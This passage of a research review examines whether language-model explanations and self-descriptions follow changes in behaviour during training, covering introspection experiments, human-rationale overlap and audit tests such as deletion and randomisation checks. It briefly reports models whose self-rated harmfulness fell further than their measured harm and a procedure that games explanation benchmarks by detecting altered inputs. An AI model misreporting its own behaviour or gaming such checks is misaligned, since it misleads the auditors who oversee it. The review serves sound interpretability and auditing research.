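loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)).

The first part of the training objective rewards the model for giving the label e in reply to the question q. The second is a behavioural regulariser, which uses the KL divergence to compare the current model's probabilities for its ordinary answers, p, with those of the original model, p₀. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The regulariser's weight, λ, was 1 in the main runs. It slows the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it, so for some inputs the correct explanation is no longer the one that was correct for the original model.

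### Two scores for the same explanation

Guo and colleagues score every explanation twice, once against the label from the original model and once against a new label from the current model. The ten cases below are invented. "A / B" means the model answers A with the hint and B without it.

| Case | Original model | Current model | Current model's explanation | Matches original | Matches current |
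|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A / B | A / B | changes to B | yes | yes |
| 2 | C / C | C / C | stays C | yes | yes |
| 3 | D / A | D / A | changes to A | yes | yes |
| 4 | B / B | B / B | stays B | yes | yes |
| 5 | C / D | A / D | changes to D | yes | yes |
| 6 | A / A | A / A | changes to C | no | no |
| 7 | A / B | B / B | stays B | no | yes |
| 8 | D / C | C / C | stays C | no | yes |
| 9 | B / B | D / B | changes to B | no | yes |
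| 10 | C / A | A / A | changes to A | yes | no |

The explanations match the original model in 6 of 10 cases and the current model in 8. The difference comes entirely from cases 7 to 10, where the two models have different labels and the explanation fits the current model three times out of four. (In case 5 the behaviour changed but the label did not.) If the model's explanations simply repeated the original labels, they would match the original model in all 10 cases and the current model in 6, so explanations that never changed can still score fairly high against current behaviour.

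In the real experiments, where the two labels differed, the explanations matched current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for Reddit verdicts and 63 per cent for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, meaning that a model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than the behaviour its labels came from. They do not claim that the model is aware of anything. The refusal result is the weakest. Hardly any training examples had an answer that would change to a refusal, and the model never learned to give that explanation.

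Training might instead have made the model's behaviour easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the current model's answers and labels for the hint task. The copy matched those labels 78.5 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the current model had matched the original model's labels. The current model matched its own labels about 88 per cent of the time, so it had an advantage that another model couldn't get by training on the same labels. The advantage also appeared in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

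Without the regulariser, the result reversed on all three tasks, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. On the hint task, the model's behaviour changed sharply within the first 1,000 steps, mostly in its answers with the hint. Only about 54 per cent of inputs still got the original model's answers both with and without the hint, compared with 86 per cent under regularisation. Stale explanations are therefore a real risk with the simplest method, fine-tuning only on a fixed set of labels. A very weak regulariser was enough to avoid them here, since the explanations fitted the current model better than the original from λ = 0.005 upwards.

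### Whether the explanation uses the same computation as the answer

If a model's explanation draws on whatever produces its answer, a change that affects one should also affect the other. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one input into its processing of another. They used pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. For each layer and token, they measured how far the copied activations moved the answer towards the other question's answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the way). They then measured the effect on the explanation in the same way.

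Across positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.527 in the unregularised one and 0.20 in the base model. This fits the idea that regularised training makes the explanation reuse the computation behind the answer. The evidence is more mixed for the answer without the hint, which the explanation also has to name. For that answer, the effects were correlated only when activations were copied from a question whose answer would change to one whose answer would not. Guo and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry.

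Shared computation could also change the behaviour to fit the explanation. In *Position*, a paper from the same group, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithful self-description as consistency between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. They point out that training can improve consistency by changing either side. If a model wrongly explains that it would ignore a hint and then starts to ignore it, the explanation has become true without tracking the behaviour. The main comparison can't distinguish this from an explanation that changed to match the behaviour. An auditor gets an accurate explanation either way, but in the first case the explanation training has changed the model it was supposed to describe.

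### Evidence against the proposed cause

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the training labels agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. In their most direct test, they made new labels at every step, of which a set share agreed with the current model and the rest were random wrong answers. With at least 70 per cent agreement, the explanations fitted the current model better than they fitted the original model. At 60 per cent or less, they fitted neither model.

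I would expect much of this result whichever account of it is right, because the labels in this test describe the model's current behaviour, so training on them directly rewards the model for matching it. The test measures how much label noise the training tolerates, not how stale fixed labels can become. The 70 per cent threshold is also specific to a learning rate five times the usual one. There was no such threshold at the usual rate, because even very noisy labels did little damage.

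Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the threshold. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples. The explanations still matched Qwen's current behaviour best, although the match fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Developers might therefore be able to reuse labels from another model, but the explanations would be considerably less accurate.

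The clearest evidence against the proposed cause comes from their own comparison of six learning rates. At higher rates, behaviour moved further from the original model, so the fixed labels agreed with it less. If the proposed cause were right, coupling should then have weakened. Instead, the advantage for current behaviour grew with the learning rate, from none at the lowest rate. They suggest that a high learning rate may make the explanation reuse the computation behind the answer, but say the question is still open. The explanations didn't improve as the advantage grew. Both scores fell as the rate rose, but the score against the original model fell faster.

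The advantage also depended on the number of trainable parameters. LoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by training only small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Behaviour drifted at every rank, but the advantage was missing or slightly negative up to rank 80, appeared at 96 and kept growing up to 256. The main result may therefore not apply when a developer uses a low rank to save memory.

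### Further training on other data

Developers usually train a model on many things besides explanations. Guo and colleagues imitated this by mixing in invented science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The model learned answers to these questions but saw no explanations for them. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5 per cent of the questions it had trained on and 79.8 per cent of new ones. A model that had the same explanation training but never saw the invented questions predicted this behaviour no better than chance. Because separate data changed the behaviour, it is harder to attribute this result to the behaviour changing to fit the explanations.

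They also mixed in four more realistic sets of text: ordinary chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies (which increase flattery), general web pages, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four runs, the explanations fitted the current model better than the original. The model also explained its new behaviour better than a model without the extra data could.

In all these runs, explanation training continued alongside the other training, so the runs don't test whether explanations keep up when a developer trains them once and later fine-tunes the model for something else.

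In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) first trained GPT-4o to predict simple features of its own responses, such as the second character. They then changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no prediction questions. On prompts where its responses had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions had shifted towards the new behaviour, but most were still wrong about it. Such predictions are also much simpler than explanations, because they cover only what the model would write, not why.

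### Training models to name the words that matter

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on explanations closer to those in the film-review example. They replaced each word of an input in turn with "[REDACTED]" and picked the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They used that word to build explanations in three styles. The model had to name the word, rewrite the input with the word redacted, or replace it with one that would flip the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit changed the model's answer.

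They trained two versions of Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three classification tasks. Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. These are the scores for the larger model on the sentiment of social media posts:

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

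The scores for naming and redacting look low partly because removing a single word often can't change the answer. For the larger model, even the constructed explanations succeeded only 30.4 per cent of the time in these two styles.

Models trained in one explanation style generally improved in the others too. Training the larger model to name words on the sentiment task also raised its score by 7.2 points on judging whether one sentence implies another, and by 4.4 points on sorting news by topic. The other two styles transferred poorly to new tasks. When the models could choose how many words to use, only naming improved consistently at each word count.

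Doi and colleagues scored explanations only against the trained model, so their results don't show whether the explanations followed a change in behaviour. The models' behaviour did change. After they learned to name words, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0 to 53.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 81.5 to 59.7 per cent for the larger one, although the paper reports no significant drop. A less certain model may also change its answer more readily whichever word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without the explanations being any better. Redacting a random word before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

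### Self-descriptions that move by the wrong amount

Some models update their descriptions of themselves without being trained to. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

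The averages are less reassuring, because the self-ratings seem to have fallen too far. On scales from 0 to 1, the harmful trivia models scored 0.71 for measured harm and rated themselves 0.62. After the corrective training, measured harm was still 0.43, mostly because of the two smaller models, but the self-rating was only 0.14. The scales aren't directly comparable, since measured harm is based on the worst of ten replies. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more complete than it was.

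Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got mixed results when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict how much their yes-or-no answers about a behaviour depended on whether "yes" or "no" affirmed it. The table shows how well the trained models' predictions correlated with their behaviour before this training and with their behaviour after it.

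| Model | Behaviour before | Behaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.736 | 0.934 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.713 | 0.719 |

Blandfort and Pawar write that the Llama model partly describes how it used to behave. By these figures, that is truer of Qwen, while Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour considerably better. The training also had narrow effects. In a separate run, it raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its individual responses from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but hardly improved its predictions of how often it would behave in a certain way across situations.

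They also show why a test needs an outside comparison. Across nine evaluations, models that saw the exact test questions predicted their own behaviour with an average correlation of 0.24. They did just as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general. A self-description can therefore match a model's current behaviour because most models behave that way.

### Testing whether an explanation moves

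A developer with two checkpoints can run the ten-case comparison on a real probe set. At each checkpoint, the developer records the model's answers to the original and edited inputs, along with its explanation of what the edit would do. The developer then selects the inputs whose correct explanation changed between the checkpoints and counts how often the later explanation matches the later behaviour. On the remaining inputs the explanation should stay the same, so a model that rewrites its explanations at random would fail on those. Asking a second model to predict the same behaviour shows how much of the score requires anything specific to the first model.

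If behaviour barely changed between the checkpoints, the developer can deliberately change it in a copy of the model, for instance by fine-tuning the film-review classifier on reviews where running time no longer predicts the label. The extra training data should contain no explanations. If the copy then ignores running time but still gives it as the reason, the explanation was stable only because it doesn't change when the behaviour does.

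The test needs many inputs because it counts only those whose correct explanation has changed. If 15 per cent of 500 probe inputs have a new correct explanation, that leaves 75. A score of 79 per cent on 75 cases has a margin of error of about 9 points. A score of 63 per cent has a margin of about 11, so it would be barely distinguishable from 50 per cent.

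## Whether settled explanations come to resemble human reasons

An explanation can change in step with a model's behaviour and still give reasons that no person would accept. To test whether training brings a model's reasons closer to people's, a developer needs inputs on which people have marked their reasons. The few measurements made during training suggest that attributions move modestly towards human reasons as a model learns its task. Training directly on human reasons makes explanations resemble them much more closely, but the model often keeps using the same evidence as before.

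### How researchers collect human reasons

A human rationale is the set of words that people think justifies a label, usually as highlighted by an annotator. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) examined six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* and found large differences in what the rationales contain.

| Dataset | Task | What the rationale contains | Average share of the text |
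|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks in comments | Every attack | 19.1% |
| SST | Judge sentiment in film-review snippets | Phrases with strong sentiment | 34.6% |
| Movie | Judge sentiment in full film reviews | Some of the evidence | 11.3% |
| MultiRC | Check an answer against a document | The two to four sentences needed | 22.9% |
| FEVER | Check a claim against an article | One continuous passage | 24.0% |
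| e-SNLI | Compare two sentences | All relevant words | 25.2% |

For the SST rationales, people rated the sentiment of every phrase, and a program kept each phrase whose rating was stronger than that of any phrase inside it, so nobody chose these phrases as reasons. In WikiAttack, the rationale for a harmless comment is normally empty because there is no attack to mark.

Annotators also disagree about which words to mark. In the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, counted a word as part of the rationale if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale had marked it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that their models mostly learned more from words marked by at least one annotator than from words marked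 by all of them.

Another problem, as *UNIREX* (2021) points out, is that human rationales normally justify the correct label. If the model predicts a different label, the comparison is between reasons for two different answers. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this by explaining the correct label even when the model predicted another.

### Scoring the overlap

The most common score is token-level F1. Precision is the share of the model's words that people also marked, recall is the share of people's words that the model found, and

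F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose three people annotate the film review "Two hours of dull dialogue, well acted". The first marks "dull", the second "dull dialogue" and the third "hours", "dull" and "dialogue". After epoch 5, the classifier's two largest attributions were on "dull" and "well".

| Human rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 | Expected F1 of two random words |
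|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all: "dull" | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Marked by most: "dull", "dialogue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Marked by anyone: "hours", "dull", "dialogue" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The same attribution looks far better than chance or barely better, depending on how the developer combines the annotators' markings. The last column gives the F1 expected from random selection, 2kh/(n(k + h)), where the model selects k of n words and people marked h. If the model selects as many words as people did, this equals h/n, the share of the text that people marked. An F1 of 0.35 is then well above chance if people marked a fifth of the words, but barely above it if they marked a third. Agreement between people sets a practical upper limit on the score. For image classifiers, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) divides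 each model's score by the average agreement between people.

Papers use the name "IoU-F1" for three different quantities, so these scores need particular care. All three start from intersection over union (IoU), the number of words in both rationales divided by the number in at least one, which is 1/3 for the middle row above. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports IoU unchanged, so the example would score 0.33. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) converts it to 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), which always equals token-level F1 and would give 0.50. Eilertsen and colleagues and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) count a match only if IoU exceeds 0.5, so the example would score zero.

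Another measure, AUC, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random attributions give 50 per cent.

### What happens when models train only on labels

The Llama-3 result in the opening section was one of nine that Fayyaz and colleagues obtained, with three models and three datasets. The models trained only on labels and never saw the human rationales. These are the F1 scores for gradient×input before and after fine-tuning, with the model selecting as many words as people had marked:

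| | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.5 → 42.7 | 36.4 → 39.2 | 40.1 → 45.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.4 → 46.4 | 31.0 → 38.1 | 37.8 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 → 49.2 | 35.3 → 36.3 | 45.6 → 46.7 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Overlap rose in eight of nine cases, but the gains were mostly small. On FEVER, the best model's overlap ended only about five points above that of random words. For the words the models named when prompted, overlap rose in four cases and fell in five.

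Attribution overlap tended to follow accuracy. Across the epochs on FEVER, the two correlated at 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. Any two curves that rise and flatten together will correlate strongly, so this doesn't show that better reasons caused better answers. Overlap above the random level also doesn't show that a model can do the task. Before fine-tuning, the three models got only 31 to 38 per cent of e-SNLI right, about chance for three labels, yet their attributions already beat random words by 9 to 18 points. One possible reason is that people and gradients both favour content words over words like "the".

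In *Enhancing Small Language Models via ChatGPT and Dataset Augmentation*, Pieper, Ballout and colleagues (2024) trained T5-Small, a small language model, to label entailment problems and imitate rationales written by ChatGPT. They compared the model's rationales with ChatGPT's, not with human ones, twice per epoch for five epochs. In one version, the rationales answered who, what, when, where and why questions about the text, and their similarity to ChatGPT's rose steadily. In the other, the rationales explained the label, and their similarity moved with label accuracy.

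Pieper and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations directly influences how well the model classifies. A simpler account is that a model that picks the wrong label usually writes an explanation supporting that label, so its text differs from ChatGPT's. The model that wrote explanations was right only 42.7 per cent of the time, 2.3 points more than one trained on labels alone.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked how much a model's explanations overlap with human rationales across several checkpoints of one training run. Related work follows other properties through pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. *ExpertLens* (2025) tracks the alignment of internal representations at seven checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares models with how people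 process sentences as they read, and reports that the resemblance declines after a turning point in pre-training.

Evidence from image classifiers is another reason not to assume that the rise continues. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compares many fully trained networks with maps of the image regions that people find important. As networks surpassed human accuracy, the features they used became less like those that people use. This comparison is between networks, so it doesn't show that any single network became less human-like during training.

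A model's dependence on human reasons may also keep changing after its accuracy has settled. Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on their six datasets. Accuracy stabilised after one epoch, but how well the human rationale alone supported the model's prediction kept fluctuating, for instance on FEVER.

### What happens when models train on human reasons

A developer who wants more human-like explanations can add them to the objective:

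loss = classification loss + λ × distance between the model's attribution and the human rationale.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether this changes what a classifier relies on. They trained on SST and applied the second term to the top layer's attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. They examined the models with attribution methods that the loss did not target, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network. The table below shows averages over 15 seeds, with AUC in the first three columns and classification performance in the last two.

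| Training | Top-layer attention | Gradient×input | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Human rationales, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Human rationales, all layers, strictly enforced | 63.2 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 92.4 |

In the second row, attention went from worse than random to strongly human-like, while gradient×input and DecompX hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the second term without changing the features it used, by keeping the less human-like computation in lower layers. By the top layer, the vector for each word already contains information from other words, so the film-review classifier could attend to "dull" there and still use information about the running time.

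For the third row, they combined attention across all layers and forced the distance close to its minimum. The other attributions then became more human-like too, which is good evidence of a real change. However, classification got worse on SST and all four other review datasets. This result comes from one pre-trained model, one task, and the SST rationales that a program had selected.

Eilertsen and colleagues trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads on the human rationales in HateXplain. Resemblance to those rationales rose on token-level F1 (0.651, compared with 0.497 for ordinary BERT attention) but fell on AUPRC, which averages precision over all possible cut-offs (0.753 compared with 0.778). They describe the resulting explanations as more faithful. Keeping only the highlighted words did preserve the model's predictions somewhat better than with ordinary BERT, but removing those words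 reduced its confidence slightly less (0.417 compared with 0.447). The ordinary BERT figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences may not mean much.

Training on human rationales can still make a classifier more accurate, but the gain may not depend on humans having chosen the words. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained some models' attention on human rationales and others' on the same number of random words, chosen where possible from words people had not marked. The random words often improved classification just as much, and neither method made SHAP attributions more human-like. They suspect that the extra training term mostly adds noise, which prevents overfitting. In support of this, models trained on shuffled labels soon began to overfit without the term but not with it, whether it used human rationales or random words.

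Human rationales had a clear advantage when the data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in some film reviews so that exclamation marks indicated positive reviews and question marks negative ones. With 75 per cent of the training reviews altered, BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews was 0.55 without the extra term, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human rationales. But the model still followed the shortcut whenever it was present. Even with human rationales, F1 was only 0.01 when the punctuation indicated the wrong label. SHAP did not reflect the improvement on unaltered reviews.

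Kamp and colleagues trained four small models on 14 tasks drawn from six datasets. Adding human rationales to the attention loss raised average performance in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations. The largest benefit they highlight was a 14 per cent improvement in F1 for BERT on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics. They had expected rationales to help most where the marked words alone were enough for a confident prediction, but this property did not reliably identify which inputs or tasks benefited.

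The random-word result concerns classification and may not hold for resemblance to human reasons. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained an image model on records of where people looked. The model's attention became more human-like than that of a control trained on the same records paired with the wrong images. Correct human data can therefore make an explanation more human-like even where it adds little to accuracy.

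### Whether people can rely on reasons they recognise

Treating an explanation as reliable because it resembles human reasons assumes that the words people mark determine the model's answer. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this on MedicalBios, where models infer a medical occupation from a short biography. Masking the words that people had marked changed 44 per cent of Mistral's predictions before fine-tuning and 14 per cent afterwards, although its gradient×input attributions became more human-like during fine-tuning. Fayyaz and colleagues think that the model learned to use more cues from the rest of the text. A reader who recognised the highlighted words as good reasons would have expected most predictions to change without them, and would have been wrong more often after fine-tuning than before.

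Human rationales can also omit words that a model's prediction depends on. In one example from Carton and colleagues, a claim concerns the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The human rationale omits the album's title, and RoBERTa's confidence collapsed when it received only the marked words. In another example, an annotator marked one personal attack but missed a second, so deleting the marked words made no difference. An attribution that included the title or the second attack would reflect the model better but overlap less with the human rationale.

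Some of the shortfall comes from the model. RoBERTa had been trained on full texts, not isolated fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained it on rationales alone, its accuracy on them improved for four of the six datasets. In one e-SNLI example, a person can see a contradiction from the marked words "sits" and "laying" alone, but RoBERTa had not learned that they conflict.

The argument for human-like explanations is that people can check and act on reasons they recognise. Jacovi and Goldberg object that a tool built to be plausible may persuade users with unfaithful reasons. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) responds that if two explanations are equally correct, the more human-like one may be preferable because it is easier to understand. For example, a moderator reviewing a deleted post can quickly confirm or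 reverse the decision if the highlighted words are an insult, but a highlighted hyphen is little help.

This argument is sound if its condition holds, but none of the overlap scores tests whether an explanation is correct about the model. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need the condition. If a classifier marks a medical report as urgent and highlights "has doubled in size", a doctor can check that phrase against the scan whether or not the classifier used it. The highlight then helps the doctor judge this one answer, but it isn't a reason to expect the classifier to use the same phrase in the next report.

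Checking a reason against the case matters more than recognising it, because convincing reasons are easy to produce. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers prompted language models to argue in two sentences that a given answer was plausible, "no matter what", and to argue separately that it was implausible. These rationales swayed the judgements of both people and language models. Someone who receives a persuasive rationale can therefore also ask for the best case against the answer. If the two are equally convincing, the first gives little reason to accept the answer.

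## Auditing a settled explanation

Drift takes little compute to measure, but low drift is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Dhayalkar himself presents drift as a complement to other tests, not as a standalone criterion of robustness or correctness. Five further checks give better evidence, although an unfaithful explanation could pass any one of them.

### How far low drift should move a belief

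Suppose that 95 per cent of faithful explanations settle during training, and so do 90 per cent of unfaithful ones. Suppose also that 80 per cent of faithful explanations and 20 per cent of unfaithful ones pass a test with edited inputs. All four rates are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. A developer who starts at 50 per cent and then sees the explanation settle should put the probability that it is faithful at

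0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

| What the developer finds | The odds change by a factor of | Probability that the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 50% |
| It settles | 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06 | 51% |
| It settles and passes the edit test | 1.06 × 0.80/0.20 ≈ 4.2 | 81% |
| It settles but fails the edit test | 1.06 × 0.20/0.80 ≈ 0.26 | 21% |
| It never settles | 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 | 33% |

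Settling is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because unfaithful explanations settle nearly as often as faithful ones. At these rates, the developer would learn more from an explanation that failed to settle than from one that settled.

The figure of 81 per cent also depends on the two tests being independent, meaning that unfaithful explanations that have settled are no more likely than other unfaithful ones to pass the edit test. If 40 per cent of the settled unfaithful explanations passed, the figure would be 68 per cent. Similar tests are especially likely to break this assumption. Deletion and edit tests both change the highlighted words, so an explanation that wrongly passes one may well pass the other, and multiplying their factors would count much of the same evidence twice.

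In an invented example, a developer has fine-tuned the film-review classifier for ten epochs and wants to know whether to trust the explanations of its negative verdicts. The probe set is 500 negative reviews of about twenty words each, all of which the classifier labels correctly. One hundred of them end with a printed running time, which the developer hasn't thought about. Each explanation consists of the two words with the largest gradient×input shares. From epoch 7 onwards, rank drift stays at about 0.03, below the developer's tolerance of 0.05. The explanations also overlap well with the words that annotators marked, which average three per review (an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for random words).

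### Deleting the highlighted words

If the highlighted words drive the output, deleting them should make the model less confident, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two scores. Let p(x) be the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input x, and r the highlighted words. Then

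comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives "Two hours of dull dialogue, well acted" a 0.94 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.41 without "dull dialogue" and is 0.91 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.94 − 0.41 = 0.53 and sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.91 = 0.03, both of which look good.

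Neither score means much without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings of the words. These are their results for a film-review classifier, averaged over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. (LIME is an explainer that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, and AUPRC measures agreement with the words that annotators marked.)

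| Explainer | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three real explainers by agreement with people reverses their ranking by comprehensiveness. A developer who chose the explainer with the most human-like highlights would have chosen the one whose highlighted words, when deleted, changed the model's output least.

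The main weakness of deletion tests is that they produce unnatural inputs. "Two hours of, well acted" is not a sentence, and the classifier has probably seen nothing like it. Its confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the text is broken. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores when they replaced the words with a mask symbol, but this doesn't solve the problem because masked text is also unnatural.

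They also found that sufficiency largely reflects how the *other* words affect the prediction. ModernBERT, one of their four models, had negative sufficiency overall, meaning it was more confident when it saw only the words people had marked. On e-SNLI, BERT's score was far from the other three models' scores. A value of 0.05 can therefore be good for one model and mediocre for another.

A model can even be built to exploit the broken text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that games both scores by detecting which kind of input the model has received. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. Few developers will face a model built this way, but the result shows that a good score does not guarantee a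 good explanation.

The practical remedy is to delete the same number of random words from the same reviews at the same checkpoint. This damages the text to a similar extent, so the difference between the two scores is better evidence than either score alone. An explanation fails if its highlighted words matter no more than random ones. The explanation in the invented audit passes, with comprehensiveness of 0.41 for the highlighted words and 0.06 for random ones, and sufficiency of 0.05 and 0.37 respectively.

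### Randomising the parameters

An explainer that ignores the model's parameters gives the same explanation at every checkpoint and so looks perfectly stable. To detect this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the explanations before and after. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation showed no change, no matter how much of the network was random.

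When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the gradient×input values, the rank correlation with the original explanation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The correlation stayed high when they took absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This matters for drift curves because Dhayalkar's measure also uses rank correlation on absolute gradient×input values.

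Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, traced the similarity to the comparison itself. They studied integrated gradients on images of handwritten digits. About 80 per cent of the pixels are black, and a black pixel gets an attribution of zero from any network, so the shared zeros push the rank correlation between a trained network and a random one towards 1. Excluding the black pixels lowers the correlation only to about 0.42, because each attribution is a pixel's brightness multiplied by a gradient term, and the brightness is the same for both networks. Even with those pixels excluded, the rank drift would be only about 0.58, although the two networks' gradients have nothing in common.

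This problem seems smaller for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and randomised its layers in the same way. The median cosine similarity between integrated-gradients explanations fell to nearly zero. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, and positive and negative terms cancel, so less of the input's own pattern remains in the explanation. But their comparison kept the signs of the word scores, and a drift measure that drops them might work less well.

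Cosine similarity has a similar problem with absolute values. If two unrelated networks give each word a score drawn from the same bell curve around zero, the absolute values have an expected cosine similarity of about 2/π ≈ 0.64, so the cosine drift is only about 0.36. Smooth maps can produce much lower drift. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which is a drift of 0.037. Yet the most important tenth of the image had an overlap of only 0.109 with the original, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. With a cosine drift threshold of 0.05, the trained and randomised networks would count as having the same explanation.

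A developer can guard against this by measuring the drift between the final model and several fully random copies, with the same explainer and similarity measure, and drawing it on the plot as a ceiling. A drift of 0.03 is small if the ceiling is 0.90 but meaningless if it is 0.037. Checking how often the top words coincide also helps. One similarity measure is not enough. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and found that one explainer's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity (a common measure for images) of only about 0.5.

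Later work found limits to what the check can show. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, since noise from one network doesn't correlate with noise from another. They also argue that a faithful explanation should change only partly when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so the explanation should give it little weight whether or not the top layers are random. In their tests with blurred image regions, guided backpropagation, which failed the original check, beat plain gradients and gradient×input. They conclude that randomisation is unfit for ranking explainers.

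Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recommend randomising from the input upwards or judging only the fully random model. One of their variants replaces similarity measures with the fractional rise in the explanation's entropy after full randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls the randomisation check necessary but not sufficient. That is fair if every layer is random, but a faithful explainer could fail the check when only the top layers are.

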